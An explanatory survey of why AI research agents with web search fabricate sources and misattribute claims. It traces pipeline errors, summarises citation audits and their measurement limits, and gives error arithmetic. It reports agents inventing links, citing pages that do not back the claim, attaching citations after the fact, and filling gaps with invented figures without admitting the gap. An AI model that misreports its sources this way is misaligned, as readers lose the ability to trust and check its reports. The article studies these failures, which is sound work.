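# Why AI research agents with web search still fabricate sources and claims

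## How research agents write cited reports and where errors can enter

A research agent is a language-model system that plans searches, reads the results over many steps and writes a report with citations. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such systems, usually under the name "deep research", and several open-source versions exist. The user enters a question and some minutes later receives a long report that links its statements to web pages. The links are meant to let readers check the text, but the check often fails. Some links lead to pages that never existed, and many more lead to real pages that do not contain what the report attributes to them.

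Bad references are expected from a language model without search, because it writes from its parametric knowledge ("memory" for short), meaning what it can state from training alone, without any retrieved text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and invented titles and authors. A research agent, however, has run searches and has usually opened pages. If its citations still fail, something goes wrong in the many steps between the page and the finished sentence.

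### From question to report

A typical run has nine steps: the agent plans, searches, chooses results, opens pages, takes notes, compresses the notes, drafts, attaches citations and revises. Real systems skip some steps, repeat others and change the order. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the same work into four stages (planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation), but the nine steps are more useful for locating errors.

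At every step, the model works from its context, which is all the text available to it when it writes the next word. The context has a fixed maximum length. If a page has dropped out of the context or never entered it, the model can only write about that page from notes or memory.

When planning, the model breaks the question into smaller ones and often sketches an outline. MS-Agent, an open-source system described in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), plans before it searches, so its outline can call for facts that may not be on the web. After planning, an agent sends queries to a search engine and gets back titles, addresses and snippets (the few lines shown for each result). It then chooses which pages to open.

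When an agent opens a page, it may receive only part of the text or an outdated copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted unguessable codes in test pages, asked commercial AI search services about them and logged which requests reached the researchers' servers. None of the services read text that appears on a page only through JavaScript. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page and did not tell the user. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered some questions from stored copies, so an answer could lag behind a corrected page by 30 minutes to more than a day. They also stored failed attempts to load a page, so the page could stay missing after its publisher had fixed it.

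Larger systems divide note-taking and writing among several agents. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, a searcher condenses the retrieved pages, a researcher writes notes with citations from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of these systems, the orchestrator receives the researchers' notes, a plan and a list of page titles and addresses, but not the full pages. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design with another layer, in which reader agents extract passages, an aggregator turns them into mini-reports, and a writer combines the mini-reports. Hirsch and colleagues compare this division of work to a game of telephone, in which a message can change each time it is passed on. A single agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. The simple agent in *Deep Research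 Comparator* (2025) can summarize its own earlier turns and then work from that summary.

Many systems write citation markers while they draft, but the system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) adds citations after the report is written. A lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside the context, because the system truncates a context that grows past 200,000 tokens (word pieces). It then starts several subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings, and combines these into a report. A separate citation agent then goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong. Other systems keep editing after the draft is complete. MS-Agent's orchestrator, for example, replaces passages in a draft that another agent wrote, and any such edit can separate a number from its link.

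### Claims, citations and four outcomes

A claim is one checkable statement, and a sentence may contain several. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example "cups can be made of glass or plastic", which contains two claims. A claim is unsupported if the source cited for it does not support it, even if the claim is true.

Liu and colleagues also defined the two measures that most later audits use. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of citations that bear on the claim they are attached to. They applied both to whole sentences, and calculated precision as

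$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations in the answer and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{ps}$ is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. For example, if the sentence is "Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol" and each of its two citations supports one benefit, both count. Recall and precision can differ widely. In one of the paper's worked examples, all three sentences are fully supported but only three of the eight citations count, so recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%.

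Liu and colleagues paid people to judge whether a page supports a sentence. Many newer studies use a language model instead, called a model judge, and its mistakes become part of the measured error rate.

An invented example will help with the rest. Suppose the water utility of a town called Port Ansel publishes a survey page. According to the page, 38 percent of households cut their water use in 2024, and among households with a water meter the share was 52 percent. A good report would give the 38 percent and link to the page. A bad one can end up in four different places:

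- It cites a fabricated source, that is, a page or work that never existed. The report credits the 38 percent to a "Port Ansel Household Water Review" that nobody ever wrote. (A dead link to a page that once existed is a different fault.)
- It cites a real source that does not support the claim. The report links to the survey page and puts the share for all households at 52 percent.
- It makes a supported claim whose source is wrong. Someone at the utility mistyped the figure, the page has 83 percent, and the report copies 83 percent correctly.
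- It makes a true claim with no source. The report gives the 38 percent and links to nothing.

The usual measures treat these errors differently. The copied typing error lowers neither recall nor precision, while the true claim without a link lowers only recall. Testing whether a cited work exists catches only the invented review. *MagTrace* (2026) tested language models on the magnetic order of materials and looked up the papers they cited. In 25% of the checkable answers from a model without search, none of the cited titles led to a paper in the databases. Some of those papers may exist outside the databases, so this figure is not an exact count of fabrications. Among the cited papers that existed and had a readable abstract, 17% of the abstracts contradicted the claim, and an existence test would have accepted all of those citations.

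*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) further divides unsupported claims into misattribution and fabrication. A claim is misattributed when the cited document does not support it but another retrieved document does, and fabricated when nothing the agent retrieved supports it. A fabricated claim can therefore link to a real page, unlike a fabricated source, which is an invented reference, as defined above.

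### Seven candidate causes and their marks in a trace

A trace is the record of a run's queries, results, opened pages, notes and drafts. For each proposed cause, the table shows what happens to the 38 percent figure during the run.

| Candidate cause | What happens to the 38 percent | What a trace should show |
|---|---|---|
| Poor source pages | The agent opens a content farm that miscopied the figure as 83 percent | The wrong figure is already in the page text that reached the model; a better page may sit unopened in the results |
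| Answering from search snippets | The snippet has "52 percent cut their water use" and omits the words about meters | No opened page behind the claim; the report's wording matches the snippet |
| Evidence lost in long inputs | The survey page is in the context among dozens of others, and the draft has "about half" | The right sentence is in the context at the moment of writing and the draft departs from it |
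| Studies merged in synthesis | A survey in another town found 45 percent; the draft gives 45 percent for both towns | The notes have both figures right; the blend first appears in the text that combines them |
| Memory displacing retrieved text | The model learned an older figure, 31 percent, in training and writes that | The 31 percent is nowhere in the retrieved text, while the 38 percent is |
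| Citations attached after drafting | The draft has the figure right; a later step links it to a press release without any figure | The claim exists before its citation does, and the cited page shares the topic but lacks the fact |
| Training that rewards a full-looking report | The survey page fails to load, and the draft has 41 percent anyway | Searches for the figure come back empty, no note contains one, and the report admits no gap |

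Reliance on snippets is the easiest of these to see. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) use tool records to sort runs into those that opened no page, those that opened a page without citing it, and those that cited a page they had opened. In one run, on 8 August 2026, a deployed assistant had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim with a citation to PayPal's own site. The claim was wrong, because Enrique Lores had held the job since 1 March. The record shows that the assistant did not read the page it cited, but an experiment is needed to determine whether reading would have helped, since the cited article was itself out of date.

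An auditor can also see when an agent chooses a poor source. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms over academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower in the search results. But to tell whether the chosen page is wrong, the auditor has to know the right answer from another source.

Evidence lost in a long input and studies merged in synthesis are much harder to tell apart, because in both cases the right text was available and the output is wrong. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked for the colour of the cue ball in pool. It retrieved documents that included the answer, white, but replied "red", which came from a passage about a different ball in a different game, kaisa. The relevant evidence was in the top three documents, so length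 is an unlikely cause here. Tracing where the wrong value came from can help distinguish the two errors. If it belongs to some other object, study or town in the context, merging is the better guess.

Merging material can make a citation incomplete or remove it without changing the fact it supports. In an AI-Q run that Hirsch and colleagues traced, a researcher's note gave PwC's $1 billion investment in AI as roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income and cited a PwC press release. The release gives the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from other documents, which the note did not cite. In another run, the orchestrator paraphrased a properly cited note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the link. Neither error came from a separate late citation step, although both look as if they did when one reads only the final report.

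Errors from memory and errors from gap-filling also overlap, since both put a figure in the report that no retrieved text contains. They differ in whether the agent had found the right figure. If it had, there was a knowledge conflict (retrieved text contradicted the model's parametric knowledge), and the model used the figure from memory. If it had found nothing, the model filled the gap, quite possibly from memory. One run can't show whether training taught the model to fill gaps, because the record doesn't include the reward used in training. That would require comparing models with different training. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which locates a failure in the workflow but does not diagnose its cause inside the model.

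Traces of commercial products also often include only what the vendor chooses to display. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct their traces from the products' web pages, and Grok's showed no planning steps. An error may also become visible at a later step than the one where it began, so someone has to follow it back through the notes.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Studies of these errors constantly use the word "faithful", and they do not mean the same thing by it.

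Hirsch and colleagues call an agent's sentence faithful if the agent's own inputs support it. This is a sensible test of one agent, but it can mislead about whether the report's sources support its claims. In one run, a search tool's summary attributed data-sharing commitments to a new US Space Force office, though none of the retrieved pages mentioned them. The researcher and the orchestrator both repeated the commitments, faithful to their inputs, and the report cited real articles that don't mention them. Conversely, an orchestrator's sentence about a Japanese study of food safety failed the test because it included points missing from all the orchestrator's inputs, although the cited article does discuss some of them. The model may have already known the material.

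Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the value in the answer. They do not count a citation as unfaithful if the page only omits the value, so their rates of unfaithful citation should be lower than rates of unsupported claims on the same text.

Wallat and colleagues use the strictest definition. They call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes that, and then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the page played no part in the answer. They call it post-rationalization when a model writes a statement first and then cites a passage that seems to fit but wasn't used to produce it. No audit of reports can detect this, because the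 text is the same as it would be if the model had relied on the page. Experimenters have to change the passages and see whether the citation changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, did this with a question about who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. They copied four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The model still named Heath Ledger but now cited the cartoon, even though the Heath Ledger article was still in the context.

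From here on, a claim is "supported" if the cited source backs it up, and "supported by its inputs" if the text a particular agent received backs it up. A page "contradicts" a claim only if it gives a different answer. A source was "used" only if it helped produce the statement.

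## Audits of finished reports

An auditor who has only the finished report can still follow its links. A program can quickly check whether thousands of links open. Checking whether each page supports the claim that cites it takes far longer, so most auditors use a model to judge this.

### Links that lead nowhere

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links in reports that ten models wrote for DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two were research agents, one from OpenAI and one from Google, and eight were chat models with a search tool. The outputs date from 2025, so the rates it reports describe an older generation of models.

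Their program requests each address and counts the link as dead if the server does not respond or returns an error other than 403 ("forbidden"), which many publishers send to any automated visitor. For each dead link, the program looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages. If it finds a copy from any date, it classes the link as stale, because the page once existed. Otherwise it classes the link as fabricated.

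By this test, the share of links that were fabricated ranged across the ten from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's agent. Dead links of both kinds made up 5.4% to 18.5%.

Rao and colleagues also pooled the two agents and got a fabrication rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight chat models. This is weak evidence that agents fabricate more, because Google's agent supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 links in the pool. Its rate of 13.3% therefore dominates the result, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%. Google's agent fabricated a much larger share of its links than Google's chat models did (4.6 and 4.8%), but OpenAI's agent fabricated a smaller share than OpenAI's chat models (5.4 to 8.8%). Rao and colleagues suggest that multi-step synthesis may blend address patterns from retrieved pages, and that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to links it has visited, but they could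 not inspect either system to check.

The archive had no record of any dead link given by four of OpenAI's chat models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Search Preview and the mini version of each), so none of their links counted as stale. A search index usually contains some pages that have since disappeared, and the other six models did cite some. The lack of stale links therefore suggests that these four wrote addresses without taking them from search results. Rao and colleagues interpret it this way too, but couldn't confirm it. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the four models gave 1,421 links in total, and about 11 would have been stale even at 0.8%, the lowest stale rate among the others. But a model that writes addresses from memory should also sometimes recall a real page that has gone offline, so this explanation doesn't fully account for the result either. A fault in the archive lookup,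 for instance with addresses in a particular format, would also leave these models with no stale links.

Gaps in the archive also make the main fabrication rates of 3 to 13% less reliable. A real page that the Wayback Machine never saved and that later disappeared counts as fabricated. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, but this error pushes the rates up, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The rates could also be too low. When they opened 383 of the "forbidden" links from a second question set in a real browser, 16% showed the page and 84% showed a paywall or a bot barrier. A barrier can appear even when the address never existed, so some of those links may be fabricated.

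It also covers only ten of the 23 models in the benchmark. The 13 it leaves out include three with a fabrication rate of 100%, which Rao and colleagues took as a sign that the systems had done no real searching. One of the three was Nvidia's AI-Q. Hirsch and colleagues traced AI-Q runs that drew on real pages, so a failed link check seems at least as likely to explain its 100% rate.

The second question set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Three newer chat models answered them, and 8.2% of the 168,021 links collected were dead. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it reached 17.4% in healthcare. However, Rao and colleagues took these links from the parts of each company's interface that list search results and sources, so a dead link may come from the search index rather than the model's own writing.

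Dead links are fairly easy to remove. Rao and colleagues released a link checker, urlhealth, which a model can call while it writes, and tested it with the same three chat models on 435 of the questions. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It didn't work as well with a small model, GPT-5 nano, which called the checker but kept proposing links that had already failed. The check was inconclusive for 10 to 20% of links, often because of paywalls and blocked requests. It also uses only the server's response, so a model can pass it by replacing an invented link with a live page unrelated to the claim. Rao and colleagues don't report testing whether the replacement pages supported the text.

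Invented sources were rare in two later audits. *OpenBioRQ* (June 2026) covers 4,863 citations that Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1 gave in answers to biomedical questions. About 35 of them, or 0.7%, had an identifier that did not exist. GLM-5.1 fabricated 15.3% of its citations, a much higher rate than the other two. Most of these fabrications were clinical trial registration numbers that it gave "based on training knowledge". Judging by the width of the confidence interval, GLM-5.1 supplied only about 160 of the citations but roughly two thirds of the fabrications. Comparable audits of models released since June 2026 do not seem to exist yet.

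*BizSage* (2026) compared a business research system with its rivals by looking up every citation in Crossref, a registry of publications. It found no invented works among the system's 894 citations, but found five from InternAgent-1.5 and two from EvoScientist. The system's own developers ran the comparison, so they are not neutral judges of the ranking. They also found that about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real citations came from unrelated fields, a problem that a link checker would not detect. *OpenBioRQ* similarly found that 15.9% of existing citations pointed to a paper that did not support the claim.

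### Pages that do not support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested this on a wider range of models in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). They ran 14 models as research agents with web search and checked whether each citation's link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the facts in the claim. They used AI models to judge the second and third checks.

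For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. The 11 commercial models had 81 to 96% of their citations on topic, compared with 61 to 69% for the three open models. Fact-check scores ranged from 24% for the open model OSS-120B to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between these measures is clearest for GPT-5.4. Only one of its links failed in 2,159 checks and 94% of its citations were on topic, but only 48% passed the fact check.

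A citation fails if the page contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves the judge uncertain. Onweller and colleagues do not report these three cases separately, so the result does not mean that half of GPT-5.4's claims were false.

Some failures may also come from how their parser pairs sentences with links. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding uncited sentences in that passage. Suppose a report on Port Ansel has this passage: "The town has had water shortages since 2019. The council raised prices in 2023. In 2024, 38 percent of households cut their water use." If the link after the last sentence leads to a survey page that gives only the 2024 figure, the first two sentences fail. A reader might well take the link the same way, so the rule isn't unreasonable. But it penalizes a model that puts one link at the end of a paragraph more than one that links every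 sentence, even if both rely on their sources equally well.

The judge also checks each link separately. Both citations in the earlier cycling example should therefore fail, since each page lacks half of the facts.

The scores also depend on how much of each page the judge was given. For the topic test, Onweller and colleagues cut every page to its first 5,000 characters, about 800 words. They don't state a limit for the fact check. If they made the same cut there, the judge would count any figure further down a long page as absent, and the scores would be much too low. They calibrated the fact-check judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't say how often they agreed with it.

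The sample may also be smaller than it looks. The paper mentions 130 questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth (83.3%, 96.7%, 16.7%), which fits 30 questions per model better than 130. If each model did get 30 questions, the 51% for the open model Pixtral Large is based on five reports.

Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited commercial products through their public websites in August 2025. They put 303 questions to nine systems, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. For each answer they built two tables with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the first, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$. In the second, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if a model judge finds that source $j$ supports statement $i$, whether or not the statement cites it. Citation accuracy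 is then

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

or the share of citations whose source supports the statement. In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven citations and four of them are accurate, so the score is 4/7.

Filling in the second table took about 80,000 judgments, but it shows whether a statement that cites the wrong source is supported by another source on the list, which most audits can't show. If it is, the system had the evidence and attached the wrong link. An empty row means that no listed source supports the statement.

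Citation accuracy for the research agents was roughly 40 to 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5 agent had the highest score, 79%, followed by You.com's at 72%, Copilot's at 62% and Perplexity's at 58%. Venkit and colleagues give Google's agent 50.3% in their table but 40.3% in their text.

Their figures for statements that no listed source supports range from 12.5% for the GPT-5 agent to 97.5% for Perplexity's, and they need more caution. Perplexity's answers averaged about six citations, of which three or four were accurate. But if 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, an average answer would contain only 0.17 supported ones. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question. The GPT-5 figure also looks odd, because the agent's percentages for relevant statements (87.5%) and unsupported ones (12.5%)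 add up to exactly 100%. The same is true of another You.com product (37.15% and 62.85%). By the paper's definitions, the two measures need not add up to 100%, so there may be an error in the calculation.

For *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave research agents 100 questions in July 2025. A model had written each question so that a published survey article would be the ideal answer. GPT-4o found the passage on the cited page most relevant to each cited statement and compared the two. The statement matched its source in 78.9% of cases for OpenAI's agent and 72.9% for Google's. Two Gemini models with web access voted on whether uncited statements were true, and 95.8% of those from OpenAI's agent and 92.2% from Google's passed. Uncited statements passed more often, but under a different test, since they only had to be true and did not have to match a particular page.

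Li and colleagues give two examples of failure. In the first, OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a method for training models to write database queries. The paper it cited does describe such a method, but none of its authors is called Kulkarni. A Kulkarni did publish on the same subject, in a paper that the report does not cite. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Li and colleagues had equipped with search tools, linked to a ResearchGate page called "Vision-Based In-Vehicle Crowd Monitoring" in a passage on counting bus passengers with cameras. The address has the usual form, with a publication number and a title, but the page does not exist.

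### How reliable are model judges?

Nearly all of these support figures depend on a model judge, and researchers who compare judges with people get varied results. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini sorted citation failures into categories and came close to the majority view of three people, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.79 and 0.88. The DeepTRACE judge did less well, with a correlation of 0.62 between its decisions on support and human labels on 100 checks. That would mean about 81% agreement if the judge and the people each accepted half of the items.

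A judge can also be consistently strict or lenient. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two human annotators. The judges agreed with one annotator 90 to 95% of the time and with the other 80 to 90%, so part of the disagreement came from differences between the annotators. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it more readily labeled claims as overstated. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient, and the audit's rate of unsupported claims was lower when Grok was the judge.

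The expert judgments used to validate model judges also vary. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported agreement between model judges and experts, and found a median of 83%, with a range from 66 to 96%. In one of these studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts who ranked research reports by overall quality agreed with one another only 55% of the time. Ranking whole reports leaves more room for judgment than checking one claim against one page, so this figure is weak evidence of how often experts agree on whether a page supports a claim. But many benchmark developers validate their model judges against such rankings.

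Even a fairly good judge can distort a low error rate. Let $u$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $f$ the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly rejects, and $m$ the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The measured rate is

$$u_{\text{measured}} = u(1-m) + (1-u)f$$

If a model judge mislabels 10% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported claims, its errors cancel out when half of the claims are unsupported, and the measured rate of unsupported claims is also 50%. When only 5% are unsupported, the measured rate is 14%. Model judges are therefore accurate enough to show that a system with a 50% failure rate has a serious problem, but not to tell a very good system from a fairly good one.

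### Why the rates differ so much

The main audits differ in what they count and in what they do when a page won't load.

| Audit | What it counts | Pages the checker cannot read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Links | Error 403 does not count as dead; other errors do | 3–13% fabricated |
| Onweller and colleagues | Each pairing of a sentence with a link | Error 403 counts as a broken link | 24–77% pass the fact check |
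| Venkit and colleagues | Each pairing of a statement with a cited source | Left out (about 15% of addresses) | About 40–80% accurate |
| Li and colleagues | Cited statements | An unresolvable link counts as a mismatch | 73% and 79% match for two agents |

The unit an audit counts can by itself change the result. Suppose a report has ten sentences with two links each, and in every sentence one link supports the claim while the other leads to a real but irrelevant page. An auditor who looks for fabricated links finds none. One who checks whether each sentence has a supporting source scores the report 100%, and one who checks every link against its sentence scores it 50%.

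How an auditor counts unreadable pages matters almost as much. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 15 lead to pages behind paywalls and 60 of the other 85 support their claims. The score is 71% if the auditor leaves out the 15 and 60% if they count as failures. In the ExpertQA test, GPT-5.1 gave 15,273 links to Reddit, which blocks rapid automated requests. Rao and colleagues opened a few by hand and counted them all as live, so GPT-5.1's share of dead links was 8.5%. It would have been 26.7% if they had counted them all as dead.

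Some evaluators use finer categories to avoid this problem. *CompareDR* (2026) tells its judge to classify a page that failed to load as "insufficient material" rather than as a contradiction, and to record support for one part of a claim as partial. Others make the test easier. In the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, the judge reads excerpts that the research system itself supplies, and a citation can earn half credit when only the source's title is available.

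For these reasons, rates from different audits can't show whether research agents are improving. Rao and colleagues report that DeepResearch Bench's own check found citation accuracy of 78 to 94%. Onweller and colleagues tested newer models, with some questions from the same benchmark, and found accuracy of 24 to 77%. The gap is more likely due to a stricter test than to much worse models.

### From a failed citation to its cause

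Even without these measurement problems, an audit would not show why a citation failed, because several causes can produce the same sentence in a report. Li and colleagues guess that the agent had learned of Kulkarni's work in training and attached the name to the wrong paper, which would be an error of memory. But the agent may also have opened Kulkarni's paper during the run and confused the two papers, or seen the name in a search snippet. The report does not cite Kulkarni's paper, but the agent may still have read it, since agents read many pages that they never cite.

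Hirsch and colleagues examined such errors from the opposite direction. Their annotators worked from the writer's inputs and did not need to open web pages, so they could see where the 0.5% figure missing from the PwC press release had come from. An auditor with only the report and the press release would have found the number unsupported and might reasonably have called it invented.

Comparing products doesn't identify the cause, because OpenAI's and Google's agents differ in model, search index, instructions and training. A gap of ten percentage points in fabricated links could come from any of these differences. The absence of stale links is the closest that an audit of outputs comes to identifying a cause, since it suggests whether an address came from a search result. To confirm that, someone would have to compare each address with the search results that the model received.

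## How errors vary with length, citation count and search depth

Research agents write longer reports than chat models do and cite more pages. Rao et al. and Onweller et al. both suspected that this lowers quality, since some of the models with the most citations also had some of the worst citations. A longer report may be less reliable because it contains more claims, and therefore more errors, or because each claim is more likely to be wrong.

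A report with more cited statements can contain more errors even when each statement is more likely to match its source. In the audit by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's research agent made 88.2 cited statements per report, and 79% of them matched their source. The model o3, on which OpenAI says the agent is built, made only 16.2 per report, and 31% matched. The agent's average report therefore had about 19 mismatched statements, while o3's had about 11.

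### How errors add up

If a report has $n$ claims and each has the same chance $u$ of being unsupported, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{all supported}) = (1-u)^n \qquad \text{expected unsupported claims} = nu$$

If $u$ is 5% for every claim in both reports, a report with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being fully supported and averages one error. A report with 150 claims has about a 0.05% chance, or one in 2,000, and averages 7.5 errors.

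Reports by two current agents are closer to the smaller of these sizes. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) counted 313 citations in 18 reports by an OpenAI agent and 961 in 18 reports by an Anthropic agent, or about 17 and 53 per report. If each citation stands for one claim, a 5% error rate would leave 41% of the OpenAI reports and 6% of the Anthropic ones fully supported. Most audits found much higher error rates. The best model that Onweller and colleagues tested had a 23% failure rate. At that rate, only about one in 200 reports with 20 claims would be fully supported.

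Errors are probably not independent, though, because an agent that misreads a page may get several claims wrong at once. Suppose a report takes ten claims from each of 15 pages, and the agent has a 5% chance of misreading a page so badly that all ten claims fail. The expected number of errors is still 7.5, but the chance of a report without errors rises from 0.05% to 46%. Reports with errors contain 14 on average. Clustering also makes errors easier to catch, since a reader can find every misread page by checking one claim from each of the 15 pages. If the errors were independent, 15 random checks would find fewer than one error on average.

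It is hard to tell from published averages how much errors cluster in particular answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that answer legal questions from a fixed set of documents. In one of them, an average of 9.5% of the claims in an answer were wrong, with a spread of 12.4 percentage points between answers. That spread doesn't by itself show clustering, because independent errors would produce about the same spread if each answer had six claims.

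### Onweller and colleagues' test of search depth

Onweller and colleagues tested whether more searching makes each claim less reliable by running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different caps on tool calls (requests to a search engine or other tool). They then checked the citations as in their main audit. Because they set the caps themselves, they avoided the usual problem that agents search more when a question is hard.

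The share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus. At every cap, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of citations were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which the models still find suitable pages but combine the facts badly when there are too many.

They don't say how many citations they checked at each cap, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. For example, a pass rate of 78.6% fits 11 of 14. For each cap, the table gives the smallest number of checks that would produce all three published percentages, assuming they share a denominator. The true number may be larger, often a multiple of this minimum.

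| Cap on tool calls | GPT-5.4: passed fact check | Smallest number of checks that fits | Opus 4.6: passed fact check | Smallest number of checks that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

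If these numbers are correct, the starting points are very uncertain. With 11 of 14 passing, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 92%. For Opus, the difference between 4 of 5 and 11 of 19 could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is even larger, because citations from the same report tend to succeed or fail together and each row may cover only a few reports.

Pass rates probably fell as the cap rose, but the 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 is a rough estimate. For both models, the seven pass rates are in descending order except for one neighbouring pair. Seven numbers in random order would be that close to sorted only about once in 700 times, although the small samples at the two ends make extreme values there somewhat more likely.

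It is also unclear what caused the fall. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls, where the number of checks seems to have risen from 14 to 98, so the test can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of making more claims. Above 10 calls, the number of checks seems to have changed much less (129 would also fit the row for 100 calls), while the pass rate fell by another 29 points. The number of claims is unlikely to explain that further fall unless the number of reports per cap varied. But the reports may still have become longer or more detailed, and a detailed claim such as "the survey found that 52 percent of metered households cut their use" is harder to support than "many households cut their use".

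Agents may also make fewer calls than a cap allows. In *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents, several systems rarely made more than a few calls, so raising the cap further made no difference to them. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many calls their agents made at each cap. If GPT-5.4 usually stopped before 100, its fall from 37% to 17% between the last two caps would have to come from something other than extra calls, such as one or two bad reports.

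The checking procedure may have contributed too. Deeper searches may well lead to longer and more technical documents. If the judge received only the beginning of each page, the scores would fall even when the agent had read the documents correctly.

Another possible cause is that the agent sees less of each source when it collects more of them. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested the effect of excerpt length with Qwen3-4B, a very small model, which wrote cited answers to 63 research questions. When the excerpt from each retrieved source grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. With sources taken from the reference lists of published papers, it rose from 37% to 58%. The model also made more claims when it saw more text, so writing more claims doesn't always make each one less reliable. Even the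 longest excerpts were only about the length of an abstract, however, so a large agent that reads whole pages may behave differently.

### More searching for short answers

Studies of questions with short answers don't show a similar decline. In *DeepStress*, some models kept improving as their budget grew, and the rankings by correctness became reasonably stable only after about 50 calls. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of browsing questions about Korea, raised the search budget from 10 to 20 calls for two models. Accuracy fell by 1% for one and rose by 4% for the other. Most models searched more before wrong answers than before right ones, but the paper warns against concluding that a larger budget wouldn't help. Hard questions probably lead to both more searching and more mistakes.

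These results suggest that searching more is not harmful in itself. An agent can read 50 pages and still write only one short answer. But neither result measures whether the cited pages supported the answers, so they don't directly contradict Onweller and colleagues.

Search can make models less likely to decline questions that have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a search tool raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0%, but reduced correct refusals to answer unanswerable ones by 12.8%. More reasoning had a similar effect on o4-mini. This matters for long reports because an agent that divides a topic into many small questions will probably include some that have no answer on the web.

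### Citation counts in different models

Rao and colleagues asked whether models that give more links have more reliable ones, and concluded that the relationship is, if anything, inverse. Google's agent supports this, since it gave the most links (113 per question) and fabricated the largest share (13.3%). The other nine models don't follow the pattern:

- The four OpenAI chat models gave only three or four links per question, but fabricated 5.4 to 8.8% of them.
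- Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about six and fabricated 3.0%.
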